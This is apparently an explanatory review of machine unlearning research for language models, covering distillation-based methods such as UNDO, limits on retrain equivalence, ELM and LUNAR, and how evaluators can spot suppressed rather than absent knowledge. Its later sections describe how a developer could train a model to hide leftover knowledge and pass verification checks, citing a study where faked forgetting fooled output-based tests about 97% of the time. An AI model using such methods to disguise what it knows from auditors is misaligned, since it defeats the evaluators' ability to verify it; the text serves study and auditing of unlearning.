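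The experiment covered two kinds of skill. In the language version, the models had 100 million parameters. The full model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the reference model trained only on English. In the arithmetic version, the models had 300 million parameters. Both learned addition and subtraction, but only the full model learned multiplication and division.

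Lee and colleagues measured agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence: average of log(p_reference / p_copy)

Here p_reference and p_copy are the probabilities that the reference model and its imitator give to the same next token, and the average weights each token by p_reference. The result is zero only if the two models make identical predictions. In both versions, training brought this value close to zero on the forgotten and retained material.

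The team then trained the models on the forgotten skill for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and used the one that recovered the most. The imitator regained the skill much faster than the reference model. A model that started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the reference, so the imitator's advantage must have come from its old weights. Even the reference model reached about 50% accuracy on the forgotten arithmetic, so the evidence is the speed of relearning.

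A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is g × w × x, where x is the question, w holds a skill and g controls whether the skill affects the answer. A suppressed model has g = 0 and w = 6, and a model that never learned the skill has g = 1 and w = 0. Both output 0 for every question. But a small training step changes g in proportion to w, and w in proportion to g, so the output changes at a rate proportional to g² + w². This sum is 36 for the suppressed model and 1 for the other, so retraining initially changes the suppressed model's output 36 times as fast.

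The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each token, so it also limits how much an evaluator can learn from the answers. If it is 0.001, an evaluator who knows exactly how both models predict needs roughly 3,000 tokens of answers to change the odds by a factor of 20, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the divergence is zero for every possible prompt, the answers can't distinguish the two models, however many the evaluator collects.

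Lee and colleagues didn't show that their imitator had reached that point. They measured agreement on text like its training data, so unusual prompts might still have revealed a difference. They also tested forgetting on broad skills, and isolated facts may behave differently.

The experiment also required a reference model and a full pass through the original training data. A developer with such a reference model could release it instead. Practical methods therefore copy something easier to produce. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model that has been given a prompt. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to adjust a model's predictions, then trains the original model to make the adjusted predictions by itself. Since these methods modify an existing model, they may leave knowledge in its weights, as Lee and colleagues' copying did.

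### Why a fresh copy removes more

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues also tried distilling unlearned teachers into randomly initialised students. They made the teachers with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens on the forget set.

The students relearned the forgotten skills more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as the reference model. A student learns only from the teacher's outputs and doesn't copy the teacher's weights, where a forgotten skill may survive. If the outputs contain no useful information about multiplication, the student can't learn multiplication from them.

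Distillation works less well if the teacher's answers still show some of the skill. In the arithmetic version, the RMU teacher correctly answered 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and 62% of those it was meant to retain, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

Other studies support both the benefit and this limit. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled models memorised much less of their training data than models trained by standard fine-tuning. But *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) describes students that acquired a teacher's knowledge of a subject without being trained on any data about it. So removing beekeeping from the student's training text may not be enough if the teacher still has that knowledge.

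Distillation can also pass on signs of suppression. In the language version, MaxEnt raised the model's average loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the loss of about 12.5 for a model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A model that had learned only English would probably still favour some tokens over others. A student that copied the near-equal probabilities could look suppressed even if it had little knowledge left to recover. Likewise, the student of an RMU model might write gibberish about beekeeping even if it knew nothing about the subject.

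Full distillation takes as many training steps as the original training, and the teacher must also make predictions for all the text. The main saving is in labelling, because Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a label for every document. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

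Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model with noise and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from these weights:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

α controls how much of the old model is lost, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with both set to 1 it is completely fresh. Distillation continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has seen all the training data once.

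A larger α removes more of the skill, but the repair then takes more compute. With α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the original training data in the language version and 20% in the arithmetic version. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train that model.

The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model that Lee and colleagues tested on WMDP. UNDO made unlearning harder to reverse, but the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% with α = 0.25, and to 25%, the chance level, with α = 0.6. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A company with the original data and more computing power might do much better, but the experiment doesn't show this.

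### Why the order of training matters

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning can reliably reproduce a model never trained on the forget set. Retrain equivalence means an unlearned model makes the same predictions, within a small tolerance, as a model retrained without that set. They studied "local" methods, which calculate their updates from the forget set alone. These include gradient ascent and NPO without a retain set, but not GradDiff, RMU or ELM.

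Suppose two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. They end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent then pushes both away from the same forget set. For linear regression, where each prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, Yu and colleagues show that

difference in weights after t steps = (I + M)^t × starting difference

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves the difference unchanged, and M depends on the forget set and the step size. The part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially. If it grows by 10% a step, a difference of 0.01 becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps. Eventually the two models are too far apart for both to match the same retrained model.

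The proof assumes linear regression with more weights than the data can determine, squared error and enough steps of gradient ascent. It also compares both unlearned models with a single retrained model. Arguably each should have its own, because the order of training would affect retrained models too. Gradient ascent would still fail in the long run, because the gap between the two retrained models stays fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. But developers usually stop early, and then some of the gap between the unlearned models may simply match the gap between the retrained ones.

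Yu and colleagues tested how training order affects unlearning in five language models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on instructions, facts about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, school mathematics and refusals, with the refusals first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first, but by only 2.9 when they had come last. In the larger models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

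Unlearning was nearly always slowest right after the model had learned the material. TOFU experiments usually do the unlearning at that point, which is another reason to doubt that their results apply to facts learned early in training.

The order of training may also affect the signs that remain after unlearning. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two wordings of an answer, along with a refusal, for each of 40 prompts. They used six training orders, then unlearned one of the wordings. The other wording survived after four of the orders but became unlikely after the remaining two. An outside evaluator wouldn't know the order, so they couldn't predict whether a forgotten answer would survive in different words.

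These experiments didn't compare the unlearned models with retrained ones, so they show that training history matters, but not how far each unlearned model was from a model that never learned the material.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a determined developer will leave signs of suppression. The developer knows the order of training and has the retained data, so they don't have to use a local method. Lee and colleagues' copying wasn't local, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Hiding suppression also requires less than retrain equivalence, because the unlearned model only has to look like one of the many models that retraining could have produced. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that retraining involves randomness, so there is no single correct set of answers to reproduce.

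### Imitating a novice

Developers who lack the resources to train a reference model need another way to approximate ignorance. ELM uses the model's own imitation of a novice, but its formula can push a word's probability below the novice's. In the earlier beekeeping example, the technical word had a probability of 20% after the novice prefix, but ELM's target was 9%, so the trained model would use the word less often than the imagined novice. Setting η to about 0.65 instead of 1 would have matched the novice for that word, but no single setting can match the novice for every word.

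This may help explain why ELM models score lower on WMDP biology than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which got around 40%. Gandikota and colleagues measured 33.1% for Qwen2.5-32B and 33.7% for Llama-3-70B after ELM, though both are much larger than the filtered models. A 70-billion-parameter model that never learned the biology would probably be better than the filtered models at using clues in the options, so it should score higher than they did. ELM removes most of the gibberish, but a score below that of a model that never learned the material is still a possible sign of suppression.

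Some of ELM's text also looks unnatural. In one sample, the model answers a vaccine question with a vague guess, then adds that the subject sounds too dangerous to pursue. A novice might make the same guess, but the remark about danger suggests safety training. Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM only in English, so switching languages might also expose suppression.

### Redirecting the model to "I don't know"

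Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, use a state the model already has. Many models decline questions about imaginary countries or creatures because they recognise that they can't answer. LUNAR shifts the model's internal activity on the forget set towards that state:

target activity = h + (average h on declined questions − average h on the forget set)

In the basic version, Shen and colleagues retrain one weight matrix to produce this shift in the model's internal activity, h, on the forget set while leaving h unchanged on the retain set. The declined questions can also be harmful requests that the model already refuses.

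LUNAR removes several signs of suppression. Its answers are fluent and refer to the question, so they don't look like gibberish or a stock refusal. When Shen and colleagues paraphrased the forgotten questions, the three models they tested gave answers that scored below 0.04 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers. If the declined questions concern invented things, the model should also treat real and invented items within the topic alike.

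But a model that never learned a fact may invent an answer instead of declining. Shen and colleagues asked about the date of a fictitious contract. LUNAR's model answered that the date couldn't be determined, while a model never trained on the contract made one up. With Llama-2-7B, LUNAR's answers to the contract questions scored 0.68 for similarity to a set of good refusals, compared with 0.36 for the never-trained model. An evaluator could look for this difference by asking about other obscure contracts as controls.

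LUNAR may also fail an open-book test, in which the prompt supplies the missing facts. Shen and colleagues observe that a never-trained model can use those facts, and they present LUNAR's resistance to this as an advantage. For an evaluator, that resistance would be a sign of interference. The team also used LUNAR on common knowledge, with a question set that includes who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. If a model is otherwise well informed about English literature but can't answer that question, it is hard to believe that it never learned the answer.

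Asking a LUNAR model the same questions repeatedly has also exposed leftover knowledge that a single answer didn't show. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most unlearning tests use only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

### Who benefits from removing the signs

By hiding suppression, a developer can avoid the cost of retraining the model without the forbidden data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes how this cost tempts developers to forge a training record that appears to exclude that data, but concludes that data suitable for such a forgery would be extremely rare. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) assumes that a dishonest developer can also train the final model to pass the evaluator's checks.

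Checks on a model's outputs can fail badly. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made image classifiers appear to have forgotten images without changing how they represented those images internally. The deception succeeded about 97% of the time. Comparing internal activity in the original and supposedly unlearned models detected more than 99% of the deceptions, but an outside evaluator has no access to that activity.

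A language model should be harder to disguise, because an evaluator can question it in many formats and languages. Training away one sign of suppression can also strengthen another, as happened with unlearning in six languages. Evaluators can make suppression even harder to hide by keeping their questions private and changing them regularly.

A developer who unlearns in good faith may prefer to leave some signs. Shen and colleagues want models to state clearly that they can't answer, because an invented answer could mislead users. Common measures of success also favour unnatural forgetting. Shen and colleagues' main score is

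100 × √(forget overlap² + (1 − retain overlap)²)

where overlap measures how much of the correct wording appears in the model's answers, and lower scores are better. On the contract questions, Llama-2-7B scored 7.8 after LUNAR, while the never-trained model scored 34.1, partly because its guesses shared some wording with the right answers. A developer who tries to minimise this score will push the model past ignorance without intending to deceive anyone.

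The developer of a filtered model has the opposite problem, because the model's answers may look suspicious and can't prove that it never learned the topic. Testing for many signs of suppression raises the risk of a false alarm. If an evaluator checks ten independent signs, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 40% of never-learned models will show at least one. A developer worried about false alarms might train the model to say "I don't know" more often, and so create a new sign of suppression.

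Evidence from outside the model's answers would be better. The developer could let an auditor retrain a copy of the model under supervision and measure how quickly it learns the topic. Slow relearning would support the claim of filtering, although a fresh model distilled from an unlearned one might also relearn slowly. The developer could also provide a cryptographic proof of how it trained the model, similar to what *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes for unlearning. Such a proof could show which documents the developer used, but somebody would still have to check that those documents left out the topic.
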